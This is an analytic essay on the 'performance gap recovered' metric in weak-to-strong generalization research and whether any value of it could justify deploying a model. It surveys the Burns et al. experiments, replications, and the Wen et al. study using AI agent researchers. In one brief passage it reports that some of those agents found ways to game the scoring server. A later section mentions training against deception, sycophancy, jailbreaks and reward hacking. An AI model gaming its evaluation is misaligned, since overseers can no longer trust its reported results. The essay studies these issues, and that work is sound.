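# How much recovered performance is enough before relying on a weakly supervised AI model

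## What is recovered performance, and what would it mean to accept a model on it?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score for an AI model trained on answers from a teacher less capable than itself, called the weak supervisor. Some of those answers are wrong. PGR is the fraction of the gap the model closes between the supervisor's performance and the performance the model would have reached by training on correct answers. At 0 the model does no better than its supervisor, and at 1 it does as well as if every training answer had been correct. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the score in December 2023, and others have since used it to compare training methods.

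No developer, standard or regulator appears to have required a particular PGR for deployment. Whether any PGR could be high enough to justify relying on a model therefore has to be argued mostly from what the score measures and what it leaves out.

### Training on tasks that people cannot judge well

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works well as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) expect that raters will stop being able to do so. Their example is an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A person rating that code can't reliably tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. OpenAI's summary of the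 work for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to such a model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) repeats the worry about unreadable code and adds that models already generate vast amounts of it.

Experimenters can't directly measure how well a model does on a task that people cannot judge, because they would need the right answers, which people by assumption don't have. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model to stand in for the human and a large model to stand in for the superhuman system, on a task where the researchers have the right answers and can check the results.

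The large model may end up no better than the labels (the training answers) it gets. It is trained to reproduce them, mistakes included, and with unlimited data it ought to do so perfectly, for a PGR of zero. But a large pretrained model has already learned a great deal before this training begins. If it can write complicated code, it plausibly also has some internal representation of whether code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only need to indicate which task the supervisor means, and a label set with many errors might be enough for that. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger. In the original experiments, the large model nearly always outperformed its supervisor, by margins that varied a lot between tasks.

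### The three steps and the score

For a given task, with a dataset and a way of measuring performance, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Make the weak supervisor. The researchers take a small pretrained model and finetune it, meaning they train it further, on correct labels. They then have it answer a fresh set of examples. Those answers, right and wrong together, are the weak labels.
2. Train the student. They finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels.
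3. Train the ceiling. They finetune the same large pretrained model again from its starting point, this time on correct labels. Burns and colleagues describe the result as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

All three models then answer test questions for which the researchers hold the correct answers. Burns and colleagues did this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their tasks were 22 language datasets, which they turned into two-way choices with roughly equal numbers of each answer; chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best first move; and reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. From the three results they computed:

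PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A student that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score, and one that does better than the strong model trained on correct labels scores above 1. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, students trained with one method finished on average 0.11 percentage points above the model trained on correct labels when the test data resembled the training data. The margin is tiny, but it shows that Anthropic's description of a score of 1 as the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver is too strong.

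The ceiling also depends on how the experimenter trains it. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared full finetuning on correct labels with a much lighter method, which leaves the large model frozen and fits only a simple classifier on top of its internal activations. Finetuning averaged 82% correct and the lighter method 72%. If a supervisor scores 60% and a student 70%, the same student's PGR is 10/12, or about 0.83, against the lower ceiling and 10/22, or about 0.45, against the higher one. When Burns and colleagues gave a student an extra round of training on unlabelled conversations, they were careful to give the ceiling the same round. Readers of other PGR results should check that the experimenters took the same care, since a badly trained ceiling raises the score.

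### What a score of 0.8 leaves wrong

Suppose the task is to judge whether a piece of code is safe to run, and half the pieces are safe. The supervisor is right 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The student is right 84% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 24 of the possible 30 points over the supervisor, so PGR is 0.8.

The student is still wrong on 16% of cases, or 160 in every 1,000. This remaining error has two parts. One is the unrecovered gap, the 6 points between the student and the ceiling. The other is the ceiling's own error, the 10 points that the large model gets wrong even after training on correct labels. In general:

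remaining error = (ceiling − student) + (1 − ceiling)

or, with PGR written in,

remaining error = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − weak supervisor) + (1 − ceiling)

PGR doesn't measure the larger part of the error in this example. A student with a PGR of 1 would still misjudge 100 of every 1,000 pieces of code. A better way of learning from weak labels can reduce the 6 points of error, but to reduce the other 10, a developer would usually need something else, such as a more capable model or more training data. Where the "correct" labels record human preferences, and people disagree with one another, some of the ceiling's error is presumably noise in the labels rather than mistakes by the model.

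The split comes from subtracting one error rate from another, so we can't use it to identify 60 particular errors that weak supervision caused. For example, the student might well be right on 20 of the 100 cases that the ceiling misses, in which case it must be wrong on 80 that the ceiling gets right.

### Comparing methods and relying on a model

Burns and colleagues used PGR to compare training methods, and it is a sensible score for that purpose. The experimenter fixes the supervisor, the large model and the test questions, then varies the method. This fixes the two endpoints, so PGR is just the student's accuracy on a different scale and ranks the methods in the same order. The rescaling makes results somewhat more comparable between tasks, since a gain of five points means more where only ten were available than where forty were. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*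 (2025) calls PGR "a commonly adopted criterion".

In a recent example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for better methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97. This is strong evidence that the agents' method beat the earlier ones on that dataset. We can't work out from the 0.97 alone how many chat comparisons the resulting model gets wrong, though we don't need to know that to compare methods.

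Someone deciding whether to rely on the model does need to know. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, draw this distinction for AI evaluation generally. Machine-learning research mostly evaluates models to compare them with each other, while a decision to deploy depends on how the model will perform in one particular use. Their example is a skin-cancer app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without ever finding a case.

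Burns and colleagues, who introduced PGR, didn't offer it as grounds for reliance either. They call their methods proofs of concept and don't recommend deploying them. They write that the trust people would need before using such methods in high-stakes settings will not come "from strong benchmark performance alone."

"Relying on the model" can also mean different things. Burns and colleagues describe two uses for a student that has learned to judge, for example, whether code contains a security hole. People could ask it questions themselves and weigh its answers against other evidence, or they could use it as a reward model, so that its judgments train another system. The second use is much more demanding, because training will push the other system towards whatever the student scores highly, including anything it scores highly by mistake. The 84% student from the example above would have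 a PGR of 0.8 in either use, but it might be a useful adviser and a poor reward model.

### Acceptance thresholds and safety cases

An acceptance threshold is a value that a model must reach before anyone relies on it for a stated use. It has to be fixed in advance because a developer who picks the value after seeing the results can always pick one that the model passes. Under the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. The Act doesn't specify the values. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that the technical standards now in preparation will either, because setting a threshold means judging which errors people should have to put up with, and standards bodies tend to avoid such judgements.

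Anyone setting an acceptance threshold also has to choose which quantity it applies to. The student above passes a threshold of "PGR of at least 0.8" but fails one of "wrong on at most 2% of cases" by a wide margin.

A threshold might fit into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; other industries where failures can kill people adopted it later. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects safety cases for AI to draw on test results, mathematical arguments, the failure of a well-motivated team to break the safeguards, and facts about who will use the system and where. A PGR figure could be one item in such a case, but the case would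 also need to explain why that figure, on those test questions, bears on harm in the actual use.

People disagree about how far AI developers can currently write such arguments. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time. Feakins and colleagues object that the safety cases proposed for advanced AI are mostly meant to justify a finished model at release, whereas in older industries work on the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired.

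### The missing answer key

A more basic obstacle to accepting a model on its PGR is that computing the score requires two sets of correct labels, one to train the ceiling and another to mark the test. Neither set exists in the situation the experiment is meant to represent. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the 2023 paper, and a similar note in the version that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, says that correct labels "would not be available in our target setting". They used the labels to evaluate their methods, which is reasonable in a laboratory. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the server that scored the agents' work had access to the labels, although the agents did not.

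A developer with plenty of correct labels for a task could train on them directly and would have little use for a weak supervisor. A developer with only a few hundred, bought from experts at great expense, could use them to test the student and roughly estimate its remaining error. But those labels would probably be too few to train a good ceiling, so the developer still wouldn't know the student's PGR. A developer with no correct labels could determine neither the error nor the PGR, unless there is some way to estimate error without them.

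In practice, any PGR that someone cites in favour of a model will come from other tasks that people can check. Relying on that figure means assuming that a method which recovered 80% of the gap on those tasks will recover about as much on tasks people can't check. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why it might not. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so a student trained by human supervisors may find it easy to reproduce their mistakes. Today's large models seem to have trouble reproducing the mistakes of small ones. When the researchers made imitation trivially easy by writing the supervisor's answer into the question, recovery mostly collapsed.

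Their other reason is that the large models had probably seen many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, in text written by people who could do them. Science questions similar to those in the test, for example, are common on the internet. No such text would exist for a task beyond human ability, and whatever the model had learned about that task might be harder to draw out with weak labels. Both differences would make the laboratory figure too high.

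## How much performance has been recovered, and does the figure hold in new settings?

Published PGRs range from below zero to 0.97. They come from different tasks, models and supervisors, so no single figure shows how much performance weak supervision can recover, and examining what raised or lowered PGR is more useful. The original experiments date from 2023, and their largest model, GPT-4, is now several generations old. Their exact numbers are out of date, but later researchers have mostly kept the set-up and often the datasets.

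### The first results

Burns and colleagues first tried simply finetuning the student on the weak labels. On their 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when they had used many orders of magnitude more computation than their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is encouraging because the method would have to keep working as models grow.

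Chess showed the opposite pattern. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got bigger. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were worse still in reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. PGR there was roughly 10% in most cases and almost never above 20%, even for small gaps in size.

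The best-known improvement is the confidence loss. A loss is the number that training tries to make small, and ordinarily it measures how far the student's answer is from the supervisor's label. The confidence loss adds a term for how far the student's answer is from its own current best guess, rounded to a flat yes or no. EleutherAI, a research group that later repeated the experiments on openly available models, writes out the simplest form. It amounts to training the student towards a blend:

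target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own guess, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor assigns a 70% probability to a piece of code being safe, and the student currently assigns 40%. In ordinary training the target is 0.7, so the student's estimate moves towards the supervisor's. With α at 0.5, the target is the average of the supervisor's 0.7 and the student's own estimate rounded down to 0, which is 0.35. This is slightly below the student's current 0.4, so training moves its estimate away from the supervisor's. If the supervisor assigned 95%, the target would be 0.475, and the student's estimate would still move towards the supervisor's.

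With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many of the datasets the student came close to the ceiling. For smaller students, the results were slightly worse than with ordinary training. On some datasets the confidence loss had no effect or made results worse, for example where larger models do worse at the task even when trained on correct labels. The method relies on the student's predictions being better than the supervisor's labels, and when they aren't, it presumably reinforces the student's mistakes.

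The other two tasks needed different remedies. For chess, Burns and colleagues used bootstrapping, in which a small model teaches a slightly larger one, which then relabels the data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR, especially for the biggest students. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, an extra round of training on unlabelled conversations improved PGR by about 10–20%. Because no method worked on every task, a developer with a new task and no answer key would have to guess which remedy suits it, and that guess can matter a lot, as the gap between 25% and 80% shows.

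Burns and colleagues took some care to avoid reaching 80% just by trying methods until one fitted the test. They set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods. They also measured how much using correct labels during training could raise PGR. Students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. Using correct labels to stop each student at its best point added about 15 percentage points to PGR on the language tasks compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. They call this cheating and don't count it as a method, but the size of the gain is a reason to check whether the experimenters behind any reported PGR used correct labels to choose their settings.

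### Supervisors that are equally accurate

The PGR formula accounts for how often the supervisor is wrong, but not for which questions it gets wrong. To test whether this matters, Burns and colleagues simulated several supervisors by taking a dataset's correct labels and flipping just enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate. They flipped labels either at random or on a chosen set of questions: the longest, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. They then compared students trained on these labels with a student trained on the weak model's own labels. The PGRs varied widely, even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

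Random mistakes do the least damage because they contain no pattern to learn. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, the correct rule still fits 70% of the examples, and no other simple rule fits better. If all the mistakes fall on the longest questions, a rule that gives the opposite answer when the question is long fits the labels perfectly. Students trained on labels with this second kind of error learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

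In a simpler experiment on science questions, the researchers used small classifiers that read features from a GPT-4-family model. When the supervisor could see only some of the features and the student could see all of them, the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly and barely improved on it. When the researchers instead used labels with the same accuracy but random errors, the student became far more accurate than its labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the general point that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so which supervisor is best depends on the student. A PGR measured with a small model as supervisor therefore needn't hold for equally accurate human supervisors, because people make different mistakes and nobody chooses where those mistakes occur.

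When Burns and colleagues included the supervisor's answer in every question, making it trivial to copy, average PGR under ordinary training fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks kept a real gain. No one would deliberately train a model this way, but the result shows how much performance could be lost if future models imitate people well. In the original experiments, larger students were less likely than smaller ones to repeat their supervisor's errors, which surprised the researchers.

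### What pretraining contributes

Burns and colleagues also worried that the large models had already seen the test tasks in their pretraining text, and they partly checked this by repeating the experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students were simple classifiers built on DINO models, which learn from pictures without labels and so couldn't have seen people doing the task. PGR was roughly 40 to 60%, which is some reassurance that recovery doesn't depend on leaked examples. However, people can recognise the image categories at a glance, so the task is far from requiring judgement beyond human ability.

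Pretraining seems to be essential. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the procedure on hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two open families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students built from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Gains appeared later in pretraining, in what the researchers describe as a phase transition. The gains also correlated with how far the model had come to represent a concept as a single direction in its internal activations, which fits the idea that weak labels mostly draw out what the student has already learned. Weak supervision may therefore recover nothing for a capability that a model has only begun to acquire, however much it recovered on more familiar tasks.

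Yao and colleagues also analyse a much simplified student mathematically. The student improves at first, then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a similar result from different assumptions. They analyse plain training on weak labels and label refinement, in which the strong model first rewrites the labels using its own knowledge. Under their assumptions, both methods leave an error that more data cannot remove. They describe a third procedure that would in theory eliminate this error, but they don't expect it to be practical.

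Both analyses are about idealised learners, and a third, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), shows how sensitive the theory is to details. In that model, the student beats its teacher under some conditions and falls short under others. Depending on the noise in the data, the range where the student beats its teacher can split into two separate parts. I'd be wary of inferring any particular limit for real language models from these results, but they give a reason to doubt that collecting more weak labels can always fix a low PGR.

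Somerstep and colleagues also ran an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. In most PGR experiments, the student chooses between two answers, but here it had to produce the solution. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained no mathematical reasoning ability from training on weaker models' solutions. Label refinement worked better, but not as well as training on high-quality solutions.

### A replication with open models

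Outsiders couldn't retrain the models in OpenAI's experiments, so EleutherAI's replication is useful. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, and tested the pair on 25 datasets, including all of OpenAI's original language tasks. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 on the team's measure, which left no gap to recover. Performance gap recovered (PGR) was positive on all of the other 21.

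The improvements were harder to reproduce. The team had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, tried three changes to the loss, and used simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to replace or filter the weak labels. None of these reliably raised PGR. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). These results are consistent with the earlier jump from 25% to 80%. As the team points out, Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about this size, and the large gains came with much bigger gaps between supervisor and student.

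So the basic effect is robust, at least on language tasks with two answers, but its size varies between datasets. Because of this variation, EleutherAI concluded that even if a model happens to generalise as intended, someone has to verify that it did, which requires a more reliable source of correct answers than ordinary human supervision.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In all of these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of examples it learned from, but human supervisors won't always be able to do that. For example, a radiologist used to one type of scan may misread images from a different machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and tests what happens to PGR when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data.

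The first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a version of it with 19 kinds of corruption. The supervisor learned from clean photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for the student. On 11 of the 19 kinds, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative.

Natural changes in the data were nearly as damaging. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly with AlexNet as the supervisor, a DINO model as the student, and plain training on the weak labels.

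| Images | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap on unchanged ImageNet, but 1.8% on average on the three shifted collections. The student was capable of these tasks, since the same model classified 95% of the wildlife photographs correctly with correct labels, compared with 47% with weak labels.

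Jeon and colleagues propose RAVEN, a method that uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on the examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which one that was. RAVEN raised average PGR on the shifted images to 16% with three supervisors and 19% with more. This was a large relative improvement over the alternatives they tried, but about four-fifths of the gap remained.

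The results on text are more mixed, partly because of how PGR is calculated. On Amazon reviews, with a small Llama model supervising a larger one, plain training gave a PGR of 31% on familiar reviewers and 11% on new ones. In both cases, the student was about half a percentage point more accurate than its supervisor. PGR differed mostly because it divides that gain by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which was 1.6 points for familiar reviewers and 4 points for new ones. When the gap is this small, PGR can vary widely. For example, one method that finished 4.5 points below its supervisor scored −263%.

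For chat preferences, Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors to judge helpfulness and then had them judge harmlessness. PGR under plain training was 22%, against 23% for supervisors trained on harmlessness from the start. The change of subject seems to have lowered PGR very little, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the students in the shifted version had three times as many training examples. The shifted Amazon students also had more data than the others. The image results are therefore the clearest evidence that a good PGR can vanish when the supervisor has to judge unfamiliar material, but the loss may not be as severe for every kind of task.

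### From 0.23 to 0.97

The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment, published in April 2026, reached a PGR of 0.97, far above most earlier results. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both are small by current standards, and the researchers chose them partly to keep each training run under two hours. They built three tasks with two possible answers each: which of two chat responses people prefer, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and whether a program is right. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. For chat, the second set came from separate collections of preferences, and for code it consisted of harder problems.

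The human score of 0.23 was the best result from four existing methods on the chat task. One was plain training on the weak labels, and another used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. The third relied on the student's own judgements before any finetuning, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge.

The nine agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem for five days, each from a different and deliberately vague starting direction. They proposed ideas, ran their own experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. The work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The starting directions mattered a good deal. According to Anthropic, agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score, which would be under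 0.7.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 0.97 probably also overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test set became part of their search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some agents also found ways to game the score. Results on tasks the agents had not used in their search are better evidence.

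The researchers tested two of the agents' chat methods on mathematics and code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

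I think this is the study's most useful result for anyone deciding whether to rely on such a model. The models and method were the same across all three tasks, and each task amounted to choosing between two answers. Yet someone who had seen only the 0.97 on chat could not have predicted the 0.94 on mathematics or the 0.47 on code. The researchers could measure those two results because they had the correct labels for both tasks.

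### A trial on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas, which was to correct the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released to the public, using the company's training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about chat helpfulness.

1. Ask the strong model, before any finetuning, which of two responses is better. Use several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
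2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each example, from its own confidence and from whether the strong model agrees with it.
3. Combine the two opinions into a new label. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the strong model's leaning counts for more.
4. Train the student on the new labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat the cycle once more.

On the small Qwen models, this gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78. On Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the held-out evaluation score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, and the researchers reported no PGR.

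They think this happened because the strong model's leanings in step 1 were too faint on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, and don't think the approach is fundamentally limited. They had asked it to answer with a single token, A or B, and hadn't tried letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two responses. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on, so an idea won't work in a new setting that lacks those features.

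Accounts of the trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic's summary for general readers says it was the agents' "most effective" method, and press coverage followed that summary, including The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The research post says it was the label-correcting method described above, which scored 0.78. I take the research post to be right, since it gives the details. If so, the trial is no evidence that the 0.97 method fails on a production model, because Wen and colleagues report no test of that method on one. A single unsuccessful attempt with a different method is also weak evidence about large models in general. But without a reported test on a production model, the 0.97 figure has no support beyond small models and three tasks.

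### The follow-up and its different score

Some of the same researchers published a follow-up in August 2026, and its percentages are easy to mistake for PGRs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each one the agents looked for training methods that would improve an open model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. In place of PGR they used what they call safety headroom closed:

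headroom closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

The endpoints in this formula are the same model's score before the new training and a perfect score on the benchmark, rather than the scores of a weak supervisor and a ceiling model. This makes the result easier to convert into a failure rate. If a model fails half the time on a benchmark and training closes 82% of the headroom, it still fails 9% of the time. A PGR of 0.82 would not account for the ceiling model's own errors. The researchers then combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The combined figure is harder to convert into a failure rate.

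The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success without doing what the user wanted. It was 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues note that these figures are biased upwards, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. They therefore also used a benchmark that the agents never saw, and on it the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

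One part of the study comes closer to the original problem of a weaker supervisor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours of work, the trained model had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% can't be compared with the 0.97, because Sonnet 5 was working as a researcher, testing training sets against a score, and wasn't supplying the labels whose errors a PGR experiment is about.

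The researchers chose these behaviours partly because benchmarks for them already exist, unlike for tasks that people find hard to supervise. They also published the work under the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They caution that the benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in use, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

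## Why set a fixed percentage, and what does it fail to guarantee?

A developer could avoid arguing about each new model by adopting a rule such as "rely on the student only if its PGR is at least 0.8". Neither Burns and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues say what PGR would be high enough, so anyone who wants a fixed percentage has to argue for it from general considerations.

### The case for a fixed percentage

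Much of the appeal of a fixed percentage is that it can be set before there is pressure to release the model. By the time a model is ready to test, its developer has usually spent a lot of money on it and may have a competitor close behind. If the PGR comes out at 0.71 and nobody has agreed on a threshold, someone will find reasons why 0.71 is fine for this product. A colleague who disagrees then has to win a debate about evidence while the release date approaches. If the company wrote down a threshold of 0.8 six months earlier, she only has to point out that the model fell short. Managers can still overrule her, but they have to do it openly, and outsiders who know the rule can see that they did.

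A percentage of the gap also seems fairer across tasks than a limit on errors. When people disagree about which of two chat responses is better, even a model trained on correct labels might match their choices only 75% of the time, so a 5% error limit would rule out every model, however well supervised. A minimum PGR of 0.8 requires weak supervision to achieve at least 80% of the improvement that correct labels would have produced on every task.

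A stronger version of this argument applies when people already rely on models trained with correct labels for some task and are content with the results. A student that comes close to such a model should be nearly as acceptable, and PGR measures how close it comes. This seems right if the ceiling is good enough to rely on, but PGR doesn't measure that.

The point about pressure supports any threshold that a developer fixes in advance, including "wrong on at most 2% of cases". The only argument for PGR in particular is that it is comparable across tasks, because it divides the student's gain by the available gap. But that division also removes the information about how often the student is wrong.

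### The PGR that an error limit requires

Let t be the share of cases a developer can tolerate the student getting wrong, which has to come from the harm those errors would do. Write W for the supervisor's accuracy and C for the ceiling's. The student must be right on at least 1 − t of cases. Putting that in place of the student's accuracy in the PGR formula gives

required PGR = (1 − t − W) / (C − W)

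The required value depends heavily on the task:

| Supervisor (W) | Ceiling (C) | Tolerated error (t) | Required PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 5% | 1.17 |
| 60% | 90% | 15% | 0.83 |
| 60% | 97% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 80% | 97% | 5% | 0.88 |
| 98% | 99.5% | 1.25% | 0.50 |
| 98% | 99.5% | 5% | −2.00 |

With a 60% supervisor, a 90% ceiling and a 5% limit on errors, even full recovery fails, because the ceiling is wrong on 10% of cases. The student would have to beat the ceiling by five points. Students sometimes finish above their ceilings, but a developer can't plan on that. With a 98% supervisor and a 99.5% ceiling, a student that recovers half the gap is wrong on only 1.25% of cases. Under the same 5% limit, the supervisor already passes, and a student three points less accurate than the supervisor would too. The developer might want the student because it is faster or cheaper, but doesn't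 need it to be more accurate.

No single percentage fits all of these rows. A PGR of 0.8 leaves 16% of cases wrong when the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, but only 0.8% wrong when the supervisor is 98% accurate and the ceiling is 99.5%, a twentyfold difference in error rate.

A fixed percentage can also penalise improvement. The student that is right 84% of the time, with a 60% supervisor and a 90% ceiling, has a PGR of 0.8. If the developer pays for better labels that raise the supervisor to 80% and the student to 87%, the PGR drops to 0.7, because the student has recovered 7 of 10 available points. Under a threshold of 0.8, the developer would have to reject this more accurate student, even though the less accurate one passed.

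### High scores and wrong answers

Published results include similar cases. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports experiments mostly on mathematics problems. A weak model answered each training question ten times, and the researchers kept the questions where its answers tended to agree. They trained a strong model on those, had it answer the discarded questions, and again kept only the answers it gave consistently. Finally, they went back to the original strong model and trained it on both sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and SciQ contains science questions, for which the researchers used a slightly different filter.

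| Task and student | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR | Student's answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, DeepSeek 67B | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 127% | 78.2% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 121% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 121% | 18.5% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek 67B | 48.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 90% | 27.1% |
| SciQ, Qwen 14B | 83.8% | 93.5% | 89.7% | 61% | 10.3% |

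A PGR threshold of 0.8 would accept the student with the highest PGR, which gets 78% of its answers wrong, and reject the one with the lowest, which gets 10% wrong. This comparison makes the SciQ result look somewhat better than it is, because each SciQ question has only two answer choices and guessing would get half of them right. The two Llama 3 results don't have this problem. Their PGRs are the same to the nearest point, but one student makes three and a half times as many mistakes as the other.

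An accuracy of 21.8% is too low to rely on that model for mathematics, but readers can't see this when people quote PGR without the accuracy. The paper's abstract, for example, describes the method as reaching up to 100% PGR on some models and gives no accuracy. PGR alone is enough for comparing training methods, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to use the model.

### Small gaps and noisy scores

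Any test score is partly luck, since a different set of questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the usual measure of that variation. A student that gets about 90% right on a test of 3,600 questions has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Dividing this by the gap between supervisor and ceiling gives the resulting standard error of PGR, which is under 0.02 and hardly matters if the gap is 30 points, but is 0.25 if the gap is 2 points.

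With that much noise, whether a borderline model meets the threshold is largely a matter of chance. A student whose true PGR is 0.7 would score 0.8 or more about one time in three. If the developer could run three independent tests and report the best, the student would pass about 70% of the time. These figures include only the noise in the student's score. The supervisor's and ceiling's scores are also estimates, so in practice the noise may be larger. It can also be somewhat smaller when all three models answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores.

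The DeepSeek result on MATH came from a test of 500 questions. The student beat the ceiling by 2.2 points, or 11 questions. Each question is worth 0.2 points of accuracy and, because the supervisor and ceiling were 8.2 points apart, about 2.4 points of PGR. The researchers recognised that the small test could affect the result, so they repeated the evaluation on 5,000 questions. The same student then scored 20.9%, the ceiling 20.1% and the supervisor 9.3%, for a PGR of 107%.

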